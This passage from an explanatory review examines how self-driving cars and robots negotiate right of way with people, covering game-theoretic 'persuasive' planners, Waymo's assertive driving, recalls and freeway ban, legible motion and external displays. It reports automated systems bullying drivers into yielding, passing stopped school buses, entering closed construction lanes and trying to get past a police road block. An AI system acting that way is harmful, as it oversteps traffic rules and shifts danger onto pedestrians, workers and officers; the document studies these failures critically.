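A courtesy term or a positive φ can discourage this testing, as long as the designers count the braking it causes as well as the braking caused by the merge. The car can also get its information by accepting a delay itself, as it does when it slows early for a pedestrian at the kerb.

### Persuading a driver to give way

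*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes a planner that tries to change another driver's intent. In its model, a leader expects the other party to yield and drives on, while a follower prepares for the worst the leader might do. Either party can switch roles. If the car approaches like a leader, the driver may conclude that the car won't stop, and so become a follower. The planner predicts how likely this is for each path the car could take, and uses those predictions to choose one.

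He and colleagues simulated a junction where whoever reached the crossing line first had the right of way. Both vehicles started about 20 metres from the crossing point at about 4 metres per second, with some variation in the human-driven one. When the driver began as leader and the automated car did not try to persuade the driver, the car never got there first in 1,000 runs. When it did try, it got there first in 87.8% of runs. No run ended in a collision.

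The team then varied how willing the driver was to change roles and how willing the planner assumed the driver was. The driver began each of these runs as leader.

| Driver's actual chance of changing role | Chance assumed by the planner | Car arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% |

The sudden drop comes from a safety rule that allows at most a 2% chance of the vehicles getting too close. Once the planner assumes that 5% of drivers won't give way, it stops trying to get drivers to yield. But a planner that wrongly assumes every driver will give way still gets priority in most runs, so a developer who judged it by travel time would have an incentive to keep that assumption.

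No people took part, and the simulated driver followed the same kind of model that the planner used to predict it, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence about real drivers. "Persuasion" also makes the method sound gentler than it is. The driver gives way because the car looks as if it won't. This resembles Fox's proposal for a small threat of not yielding, although He and colleagues limit the risk that their car may take.

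### Choosing between equilibria

Like the game of chicken, the merge has one equilibrium in which the car goes first and another in which the driver does, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to choose either. If the software picks one and the driver expects the other, the two may crash or both stop. Huang and colleagues warn against planners that compute a single equilibrium and assume everyone will follow it. Making the car the leader settles who goes first only within the software, because the driver may also think she is leading.

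Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, leave the choice open for longer. Their planner, BIBeR, starts with 128 possible paths for the car and five predicted paths for each vehicle around it. It then adjusts the weight of each path over ten rounds. In each round, every vehicle in turn gives more weight to the paths that work best against what the others currently seem likely to do:

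new weight = old weight × exp(confidence × reward)

The confidence depends on how well the adjusted forecasts have matched a driver's recent movements compared with the original forecasts. If a driver isn't reacting as the game predicts, the car adjusts its forecast for her less and drives more conservatively.

In 30 simulated lane changes with traffic trained to behave like human drivers, BIBeR scored 70.0 out of 100. A planner that chose from the same kinds of paths but ignored other drivers' reactions scored 63.4. BIBeR did slightly worse on two sets of more routine driving, scoring 87.4 against 88.5 on one and 86.5 against 89.5 on the other. Planning around reactions seems to help most where drivers are competing for the same gap.

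Distelzweig and colleagues also tried starting from joint predictions, in which the vehicles had already settled who would go first. This worked worse, they think, because it tied the car to one outcome even when another would have served it better. When there are several equilibria, BIBeR therefore looks for one that suits the car, which may be efficient but brings back the risk of bullying. In another test, the first round of adjustment raised the progress score from 47 to 87 but lowered the collision-avoidance score from 99.3 to 98.0. The collision-avoidance score recovered to 98.9 by the tenth round.

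### Imperfect drivers and limited computing time

Sadigh's thesis avoids solving the full game between car and driver because it is intractable when both can steer and accelerate continuously, and because people tend not to play equilibrium strategies in everyday tasks. The leader-follower version saves computing time by modeling the driver as reacting to the car without trying to influence it, but it still assumes that she picks the best response.

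*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) preserves more of the game between the car and human drivers by splitting it into two levels. One program solves a strategic game that looks further ahead. A second plans the car's exact movements over a shorter period, using the value of the strategic game to judge the position those movements will leave the car in. The plan can therefore account for benefits that lie beyond the shorter period, such as those of starting to overtake. The method also works if drivers are only noisily rational.

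This kind of randomness accounts for small mistakes better than it accounts for a driver who has misunderstood the situation. Sadigh therefore also checks what happens when the learned model is wrong, using a method called falsification to search for departures from the predicted behaviour that would make the car's plan unsafe. This can show that a merge is safe only if the driver brakes almost exactly as predicted, but its usefulness depends on how large a departure the designers allow for.

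A car can also react to people without solving a game. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an algorithm based on how human drivers behave at intersections when it is unclear who should yield. In a virtual-reality driving simulator, people had better experiences with a car using this algorithm than with one that always yielded or one that never did. They apparently didn't want priority every time, even though it would have saved them some waiting. The study measured drivers' experiences in a simulator, so it can't show whether the responsive car would be safer on a road or whether pedestrians would feel the same.

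## Assertive driving by robotaxis

People have complained that Waymo's robotaxis give way too much and, more recently, that they give way too little. For years the cars yielded very readily. Bindley describes a regular passenger in San Francisco, Jennifer Jeffries, who avoided taking them downtown because they weren't agile enough. One once got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

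By late 2025, Waymo had deliberately changed how its cars drove. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He said Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. The change may also have made the cars harder to exploit at stop signs.

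Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped on a road with a double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross the line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human driver would cross it to get round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do so too. This could prevent some standoffs like the one in November 2024, when two Waymo cars sat behind a delivery van. But passing the truck puts the car in the oncoming lane. It delays nobody if it waits for a gap, but if it pulls out and relies on an oncoming driver to brake, as a selfish leader-follower planner would, it shifts its delay to that driver.

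Witnesses told Bindley about several incidents. Sophia Yen, a startup founder, watched two Waymo cars zigzag between lanes in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo went at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. When Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, the car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. In San Bruno, police pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

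Not all of this driving was pushy towards other people. The U-turn broke a rule, but Bindley doesn't describe anyone having to make way for it. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents, so it isn't clear which of these behaviours Waymo intended. The witnesses were used to very cautious cars, so they may have noticed driving that they would have ignored in an ordinary taxi.

### Stalls and recalls

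The cars still got stuck after the change. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which San Francisco officials said that police often had to help with stalled robotaxis. City leaders in Austin said that Waymo's cars had obstructed emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting in March 2026. San Francisco residents also reported close calls with pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren and wheelchair users. More assertive driving may get a car past a delivery truck but not help it at an emergency scene, where it has to interpret the situation.

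CNN found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. These sources differ in quality, since a police report at least records that an officer attended, while a lawsuit gives one side's account and a video shows only what someone chose to film. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may be true, but the ride count is a poor basis for comparison, because a car meets many people on each ride and hardly any would file a complaint about having to step back.

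Recall documents give firmer counts. Companies that recall vehicles in the United States report the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo described one fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) and another in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures for a third.

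| Recall | What the cars did | Period | Events counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still signalling them to stop | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 11 April to 18 May 2026 | 13 entries |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 1 October to 9 November 2026 | 11 incidents |

These are minimum figures. The first known school-bus incident, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, so it isn't among the 12. Police in California could not cite a driverless car at the time, so a count of citations would also miss any incidents there.

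The school-bus fault began with Waymo's rule that its cars should not block priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle. They drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, which tells drivers to wait because children may be crossing.

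Waymo's fix made staying stopped for the signals a higher priority than getting out of the way, so it did not depend on predicting the bus's movements correctly. The fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into cars passing stopped school buses, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

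Waymo did not attribute this fault to its assertive style, though the timing suggests a link. The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, the month of Yen's tunnel ride and the San Bruno U-turn. The stated cause was a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing others, which was also Ludwick's reason for making them assertive. A car that puts too much weight on keeping traffic moving can endanger people even if it gives no weight to its own travel time.

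### What crash rates leave out

Waymo answers criticism mainly by citing its crash record. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, by the company's latest figures, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The figures cover Waymo's "rider-only" miles, which are driven with no human driver on board.

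A comparison like this measures crashes per mile against a benchmark, the rate for human drivers. Waymo calls its benchmarks statistically comparable, which requires the human figures to come from similar roads and count the same kinds of crash. City streets and freeways have different risks, and people often don't report minor collisions that a robotaxi's sensors would record. The percentages are Waymo's own, so an independent assessment would need to check both points.

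Serious crashes are also rare, so a few can change the percentage noticeably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robotaxis had one serious crash and human drivers would have had 20 over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, but one more robotaxi crash would make it 90%. The 82% figure should be steadier because injury crashes are more common.

In December 2025, Waymo reported a 91% reduction in serious crashes, which gives no sign that assertive driving caused more of them. But if this figure, like the earlier one, covers all the miles driven so far, it includes years of cautious driving that could hide a recent change.

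Even a perfectly fair crash comparison wouldn't show whether a car bullies people, because two parties collide only if neither gets out of the way in time. If a car keeps coming and a pedestrian jumps back, no crash is recorded, so the more reliably people jump, the safer the car looks. A good crash record is therefore compatible with a fault like the one in Waymo's cars, which drove past school buses when they should have stayed stopped. Waymo reported no collisions from that fault. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

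Researchers could measure the near misses directly. One common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two parties would meet if neither changed course or speed:

time to collision = distance apart / closing speed

A car 15 metres from a pedestrian and travelling at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The lowest value during an encounter shows how close it came to a crash, but not who prevented it. For that, an analyst can look at how hard the other party had to brake:

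braking needed = speed² / (2 × distance available)

If a robotaxi edges into the path of a driver travelling at 10 metres per second and stops there, the driver must brake at 2 metres per second squared to stop in time if the robotaxi is 25 metres away, and at 4 metres per second squared if it is 12.5 metres away. A robotaxi that often causes hard braking is making progress by putting a burden on other people.

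Both measures miss cases where a pedestrian has priority at a crosswalk but stays on the kerb because the car doesn't slow. The car and the pedestrian never come close, and nobody brakes. To count these cases, observers would have to record who had priority in each encounter and who went first.

The results would also need a human baseline. At the Munich zebra crossing that Lee and colleagues observed, little more than half of the vehicles stopped for the pedestrian, so a robotaxi could fail to stop fairly often and still match human drivers. A robotaxi's sensors track the people around it, so companies could calculate most of these measures from their own recordings. Maxwell notes that Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed.

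### The freeway ban of November 2026

California's regulator acted against Waymo in November 2026, although nobody had been hurt in the incidents it cited. On two days that April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company stopped driving on freeways, changed the software and began returning to them on 25 June.

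The changes did not solve the problem. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a rolling road block, also called a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes to stop anyone from passing, usually so crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo tried to pass the police cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In the video, an officer swerves in front of it to slow it down.

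On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The restriction applies to both of the company's driverless permits, one for carrying passengers and one for testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It also cited the traffic break, which was more famous but happened only once, while the construction-zone entries had continued after Waymo's earlier fixes.

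Waymo pointed out that the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The DMV was still concerned about the workers inside the closures. People on foot behind a row of cones may not be watching for a car and have little protection if one drives through. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can return.

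Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the company's only remedy is to stay off freeways. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic.

### Why an officer's signal is hard to read

Waymo's recall over junctions where someone directs traffic followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, the same day as the road block on Interstate 280.

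The cues discussed so far, such as a pedestrian's step towards the road, help software estimate what someone will probably do. An officer's signal, such as a raised palm, changes what the car is allowed to do, whatever the officer does next. It can also override a green light or a lane marking, which the software otherwise treats as reliable. So before obeying, the car has to establish several things beyond the probability that someone will cross.

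A robotaxi must know who is signalling to it. Police officers, road workers and crossing guards all direct traffic, and so do helpful strangers when the traffic lights fail. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer. Clothing and a marked car help identify who has authority, but anyone can put on a reflective vest.

The car must also identify whom the signal is for. An officer may hold back one lane while beckoning the next, and drivers in both lanes see both gestures. Human drivers tell which gesture is meant for them from where the officer is facing and looking, and from what other drivers do.

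Finally, the car must keep following an officer's order to wait even if a lorry then blocks its view of the officer. Software that relies only on what its sensors currently detect may go back to obeying the traffic light, which could be green. Waymo has not said whether this caused the collision, but a car that loses sight of an officer needs some rule for how long the last instruction applies.

A rolling road block is even harder to interpret because officers give the instruction through the way they drive and need not make a gesture. Without its lights, a police car weaving slowly across a freeway would look like a hazard, and the sensible response might be to get past it. In its earlier recall over construction zones, Waymo said its software sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Something similar may have happened on Interstate 280, but the company has not said so.

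A robotaxi should need much better evidence of authority before it obeys a signal to go than before it obeys a signal to stop. If it stops for a stranger's raised hand on a city street, it usually loses only a little time, but if it drives through a red light because a stranger waved, someone could die. But anyone could then stop a robotaxi by raising a hand, which would make exploitation easier, and stopping on a freeway is itself dangerous.

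California also lets officials instruct the cars without gestures. Under new rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, they can send a company an electronic order for its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The order makes clear who is giving it, with what authority and to which cars. This suits a fire or a shooting but is too slow for a traffic break, because a car at 100 km/h travels more than three kilometres in two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, but a car at that speed would still travel about 800 metres in that time.

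### Telling assertiveness from bullying

An assertive car and a bullying one may both edge forward, and both may get through sooner than a polite one. Three questions can help to separate them:

- Did the car have priority?
- Could the other party have refused to give way without being put in danger?
- If they had refused, would the car have stopped?

A car with priority doesn't bully a pedestrian waiting at the kerb by keeping its speed, but it must still try to stop if she steps out. A car without priority can prompt another driver to give way, for instance by creeping forward at a junction. This is assertive if the other driver can safely refuse and the car would then stop, and bullying otherwise.

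The last two questions can have different answers. Even a car programmed to stop for everyone may already be too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, and then she can't safely refuse.

When someone gives way to a robotaxi, bystanders can rarely tell whether the car would have stopped if that person had kept going. The company could often find out by replaying its recording of the encounter in a simulator and having the other party continue instead of giving way.

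Schreiber had priority at the crosswalk, and the car waited until he had passed its front before it accelerated. He was startled, but he did not have to change his pace or step aside. Going by his account, the car yielded to him, so this wasn't bullying. If he had dropped something and turned back, the other two questions would matter, and the answers would depend on how quickly the car was accelerating and whether it was still tracking him. A short wait before moving off would have left more room for him to turn back and delayed the passenger by perhaps a second.

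The car on Interstate 280 does much worse. It had no priority, since the police had taken control of every lane. The officer could refuse to let it through only by swerving in front of it, which was dangerous. The car did slow down once it was blocked, so the answer to the third question may be yes, but the officer had to force it to. That makes it attempted bullying, even if the software never recognised a road block. A car can avoid this without understanding what the police are doing. The first traffic break Hogan met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police cars.

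## Showing intent through movement

People who meet a robotaxi or a delivery robot judge what it will do mostly from how it moves. Designers can help by choosing movements that people interpret quickly and correctly.

### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early and with confidence. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable motion to the scrawl friends would expect in someone's diary, and legible motion to the careful handwriting that person uses for other readers.

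A robot may have to move in a way people don't expect to show its goal early. Suppose its arm reaches for the right-hand of two bottles standing close together. People who know the target expect a straight reach, but for most of the way a straight reach could be heading for either bottle. If the hand swings out to the right first, the goal is clear sooner but the path looks odd.

To measure legibility, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa turn the noisily rational model round, so that the robot assumes people expect it to take efficient paths. If efficiency means a short path, the observer judges each possible goal by how much of a detour the robot would have made to reach it:

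detour = distance travelled so far + shortest distance left to the goal − shortest distance from the start to the goal

P(goal | movement so far) = prior × exp(−w × detour) / sum of the same product over all the goals

The number w sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal. The legibility score then averages the probability of the true goal over the whole path:

legibility = sum of (weight × P(true goal | movement so far)) / sum of the weights

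The weight at each moment can be the time remaining, so early moments count most. The score is 1 if an observer is certain of the right goal from the start.

Suppose a robot is driving down the middle of a wide corridor and a person is standing six metres ahead. There are two gaps it can pass through, centred one metre to either side of her, and at first she thinks it is equally likely to take either. The robot has chosen the gap on its right. The table compares three paths, with w set at 5 per metre for illustration.

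| Path | Length | P(right) after 1 m | After 2 m | After 4 m | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead for 4 m, then across to the gap | 6.24 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Directly to the gap | 6.08 m | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Across within the first 2 m, then straight ahead | 6.24 m | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The direct path is the most predictable because it is the shortest. Moving across early adds about 15 centimetres and shows much sooner which side the robot has chosen. Moving across late adds the same distance but leaves the person approaching it unsure for four metres. She may pick the same side before the robot's choice is clear, which can lead to a deadlock.

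Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory online with 432 people, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants rated how well a path matched the one they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned points for being right and early. They averaged 6.75 points with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, a small effect in the expected direction. Random guessing would have earned about 2.5.

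The supposedly predictable path matched people's expectations for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, each gave a different answer. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought HERB would push against that object for support. Designers can't assume that people agree on how an unfamiliar machine will move, as they largely do for a human arm.

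Exaggeration also has a limit. The software can keep raising the legibility score by making the path swing wider, so Dragan and Srinivasa capped how far a path could depart from the efficient one. In a test with 297 people, legibility improved as they loosened the cap, then levelled off. They showed another 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the widest swing were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

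### How pedestrians read braking

A car in its lane has little room to swerve, so it shows its intent mainly through speed. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, had 30 people cross a virtual one-lane road in front of a driverless car. The car started 3 or 6 seconds away, at 25, 40 or 55 km/h. It either braked from the start, held its speed and then braked harder, or never slowed. When it started 6 seconds away at 40 km/h, the early-braking car slowed at about 1 m/s², while the late-braking car held its speed for 3.4 seconds and then slowed at 2.3 m/s². Both stopped 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

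Everyone crossed in front of the cars that braked, but more people set off before the car had stopped if it braked early. When it braked late, people tended to wait for a complete stop, which delays both them and the car.

When the car started 6 seconds away, people began crossing before it gave any clear sign of braking in 31 to 44 of the 60 trials in each condition. The numbers were similar for cars that never braked, so these people were apparently judging the gap alone. Early braking helps those who are still at the kerb.

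In a second task, the same people watched parts of each approach and judged whether the car was stopping for them. They recognised early braking better than late braking, but they also tended to mistake a low speed for yielding. When the car held a steady 25 km/h from 6 seconds away, nearly 90% thought at first that it was stopping, compared with 65% when it started 3 seconds away. Hardly anyone walked out in front of a non-yielding car that started 3 seconds away, so people don't act on this impression alone. But a car that slows near a crossing out of general caution may look as if it is offering to wait.

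A real driver also reacts to the pedestrian. *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analysed drivers' braking in the linked-simulator experiment that Kalantari and colleagues also used. Each driver and pedestrian had to imagine being late for a meeting. The analysis covers 1,279 encounters in which the car was 3 to 7 seconds away when the pedestrian stepped into view. The table gives the most common values for each outcome.

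| Who went first | Car's average deceleration | Distance from the pedestrian when braking peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, after soft early braking | 0.18 m/s² | 72 m |
| Pedestrian, after hard late braking | 2.88 m/s² | 22 m |
| Car | 0.02 m/s² | 32 m |

Yang and colleagues conclude that pedestrians respond to braking that is either soft and early or hard and late, while soft, late braking often leads to the car going first. Soft, early braking may have less effect than this suggests, because a car 72 metres away at the 48 km/h limit is more than five seconds from the pedestrian, and many people would cross through that gap without any braking. The analysis accounts for the size of the gap, but the team acknowledges that a pedestrian's movements may have caused some of the braking.

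The drivers also steered away from the pedestrian's side by an average of 24 centimetres when they went first and 15 centimetres when they yielded. A pedestrian would hardly notice that nine-centimetre difference on its own.

How hard a car should brake is less clear. *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment by Fuest and colleagues in which the car stopped five metres from the pedestrian. People preferred the car to start braking 25 metres away rather than 16, but they took longer to recognise what it was doing when it braked earlier. Fuest and colleagues thought participants might have used the extra time to become confident. But a car that spreads its braking over 20 metres instead of 11 also brakes about half as hard, so its change of speed is harder to see. A car may therefore need to brake early but still firmly enough for people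 to notice.

A creeping car is harder to read than one that brakes or drives on. A car rolling at walking pace may be yielding, about to go, or unsure about something else, such as a cyclist on its far side. Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, found that an external display was particularly helpful when a car was too slow to be an obvious threat but fast enough to make people doubt it would stop.

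Drivers can reduce this doubt by exaggerating how they yield. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* describes evidence that pedestrians take pronounced braking, or stopping well short of them, as a cue to cross. Like the early move across the corridor, stopping short is slightly inefficient but easier to read.

### Making room in a corridor

Indoor robots can show their intent by moving aside. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when a robot does this from much further away than usual. Their robot delivers parcels in apartment buildings in Toyota Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji. It is 65 centimetres wide and normally travels at 0.4 metres per second. When it detects someone within eight metres ahead, it moves from the middle of the corridor to the left, the customary side in Japan.

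The team chose eight metres after a pilot study with ten people. When the robot moved aside at six metres, participants found it uncomfortably close, and at ten metres some found the movement confusing, perhaps because they didn't connect it with themselves. When the robot drove along the side throughout, some people were anxious that it might suddenly change position.

In the main study, 42 company employees walked through a 15-metre mock-up hallway and met the robot head on and at a blind corner. The researchers compared moving aside at eight metres with three other behaviours: keeping a constant speed and avoiding collisions at short range, stopping within 1.2 metres of the person, and slowing down within 1.2 metres. Participants rated each encounter on seven-point scales, and the researchers excluded one who had deliberately provoked the robot from the analysis.

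In the head-on encounters, the robot that moved aside early scored 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly better than keeping a constant speed, slowing down or stopping. It scored 5.43 for politeness, which was significantly better than the first two but not significantly better than stopping. People didn't walk any faster with it, although some felt they had. At the blind corner, where the person and the robot couldn't see each other from far away, no behaviour was clearly best.

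The distance matters partly because the robot moves sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second. If a person approaching at 1.4 metres per second is eight metres away, she and the robot meet in about 4.4 seconds, which gives the robot time to move almost 90 centimetres aside. If she is only 1.2 metres away, it can move about 13 centimetres, which she might not notice.

The study's main experiment tested moving aside only at eight metres, so another distance may work better. The robot that moved early also ended up 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the others, so people may have liked the extra room as much as the early signal. The participants worked for the company that made the robot. Children, older people and people with disabilities may react differently.

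Other corridor studies suggest that people like to see a robot adjust to them. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (Senft, Satake and Kanda, 2022) had a robot copy two movements people make when they squeeze past each other, turning the body and sliding. The 23 participants preferred a robot that turned its body, and rated sliding as warmer. According to *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), Pacchierotti and colleagues found that a robot could pass too close for comfort, but that a very wide detour looked inefficient.

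People disagree most about stopping. Shiba and colleagues cite a web survey by Tsui and colleagues that showed people video clips of four kinds of robot passing someone in different ways. Viewers rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour, and fast passing as the least. But in Shiba and colleagues' pilot study, where people met the robot in person, stopping generally got the lowest ratings. Unlike video viewers, people who meet a robot have to work out how to get past it. One participant in the main study said that when the robot stops, "it also kind of stops me".

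### Costs and limits

The detour in the corridor example added only 15 centimetres, but a robot may have to swing much wider when its possible goals are close together. Several people may also be watching. *Legibot* (2024) considers a service robot that brings an item to one person in a group, where everyone nearby is both an observer and a possible destination. If three people sit side by side, the robot can swing left to show that it is coming to the person on the left. If it is coming to the person in the middle, a swing to either side points to a neighbour, and Dragan and Srinivasa found that a straight path is the most legible in that case.

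Observers also see the same movement from different places. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that calculates legibility from the observer's viewpoint and accounts for objects that block the view. Viewpoint matters for braking because a pedestrian directly ahead sees a car mainly as a growing shape, while someone further along the pavement can see it slow against the background. A movement that helps one person may also inconvenience another. When the Woven City robot makes room for someone in the corridor, it moves closer to the doors on its left, where a resident may be about to come out.

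Legible movement can be inconsiderate. The legibility score rewards a robot for revealing its goal, whatever the goal is. Tian and colleagues note that some drivers accelerate to show they mean to go first. A pedestrian can easily read that signal, but the driver may still be bullying her.

A robot that always stops for people loses little time in a quiet building. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes less than two seconds to get from 1.2 metres in front of the Woven City robot to its far end. But in a crowd, a robot that always stops would get stuck like the reactive planner at Caltech. If the corridor is wide enough, moving aside early lets both the robot and the person keep going.

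## External displays on automated vehicles: what user studies find

Pedestrians can be unsure whether a car will stop even when its approach is well planned, especially if it is creeping forward. People rarely need explicit signals from human drivers, but a driver can wave when an encounter is awkward. External displays, or eHMIs, are meant to provide such signals when a car has no driver. In user studies, people generally like these displays and feel safer with them, but some have followed a display's signal into the path of a car.

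### Kinds of display and kinds of message

Designers have tried five main kinds of display.

| Kind | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light band | A strip of LEDs pulses when the car yields | Needs no shared language | People have to learn what it means |
| Text | "Braking" or "Walk" on the windscreen | Clear to anyone who can read it | Excludes small children and people who don't know the language |
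| Symbol | A walking figure | Familiar from traffic lights | Can look like an official signal to cross |
| Projection | A zebra crossing or the car's path, shown on the road | Several people can see it from different angles | Hard to see in bright sun, bad weather or on uneven ground |
| Sound | Speech or a chime | Reaches people who can't see the car | Traffic noise can drown it, and everyone nearby hears it |

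In the survey of 153 people described earlier, *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, respondents ranked text as the most necessary feature and a loudspeaker as the least. But they repeatedly pointed out in written comments that blind people would need sound.

*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 97% of external display designs focus on showing that the car will yield. The paper's own design instead projects the car's path for the next three seconds onto the ground. Eighteen people tried it in a virtual space that pedestrians shared with small vehicles, and they felt safer with the projection than without it. But eight of them thought pedestrians should have priority there and felt that the projected paths invaded their space.

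A message can describe what the vehicle is doing ("Braking") or instruct the pedestrian ("Walk"). Researchers call the first kind allocentric and the second egocentric. The software can measure whether its car is braking, and a pedestrian can check by watching. Instructions are riskier because whether it is safe to walk also depends on vehicles in other lanes, which the software may not have detected. If a cyclist is overtaking on the car's far side, a pedestrian who follows "Walk" could be hit, even though "Braking" would still be true. An instruction is also ambiguous when two people are waiting at the kerb and the car has stopped for only one of them.

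### What displays improve

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether one display could serve everyone on the road. Forty people took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality. Pedestrians walked, cyclists pedalled a stationary bicycle facing a wind machine, and drivers used a steering wheel and pedals. The automated car had a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed slowly to show that the car was yielding.

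The team also used three levels of distraction: no distraction, people standing near the road, and a cyclist or pedestrian crossing the participant's path. Each participant completed 18 trials, covering every combination of role and distraction with and without the light. The automated car yielded in all of them.

| Rating | Scale | Without the light | With the light | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
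| Mental demand | 1 to 20 | 10.24 | 7.81 | 0.47 |
| Feeling of safety | −3 to +3 | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| Trust | 1 to 5 | 2.97 | 3.72 | 0.51 |
| Understanding of the car | 1 to 5 | 3.11 | 3.93 | 0.55 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that the light accounts for once other factors, including lasting differences between participants, are excluded. Values around 0.5 are very large, partly because those differences are excluded. By another of the team's measures, a randomly chosen safety rating from the condition with the light would be higher than one from the condition without it about 70% of the time.

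The light changed behaviour much less. With it, drivers entered their junction 1.3 seconds sooner, cyclists entered theirs 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians showed no significant difference. The cyclists had priority over the automated cars turning across their path, so they didn't need a signal to proceed, but some may have waited for one.

Colley and colleagues designed the drivers' junction so that following the traffic rules produces a deadlock. It is a four-way junction in Germany with no signs or traffic lights, where drivers give way to traffic from the right and a driver turning left also gives way to oncoming traffic. The participant wants to turn left. A human-driven car on her right and the automated car facing her are also signalling left. She has to give way to the car on her right, which has to give way to the automated car on its own right. The automated car has to give way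 to the participant because she is coming towards it.

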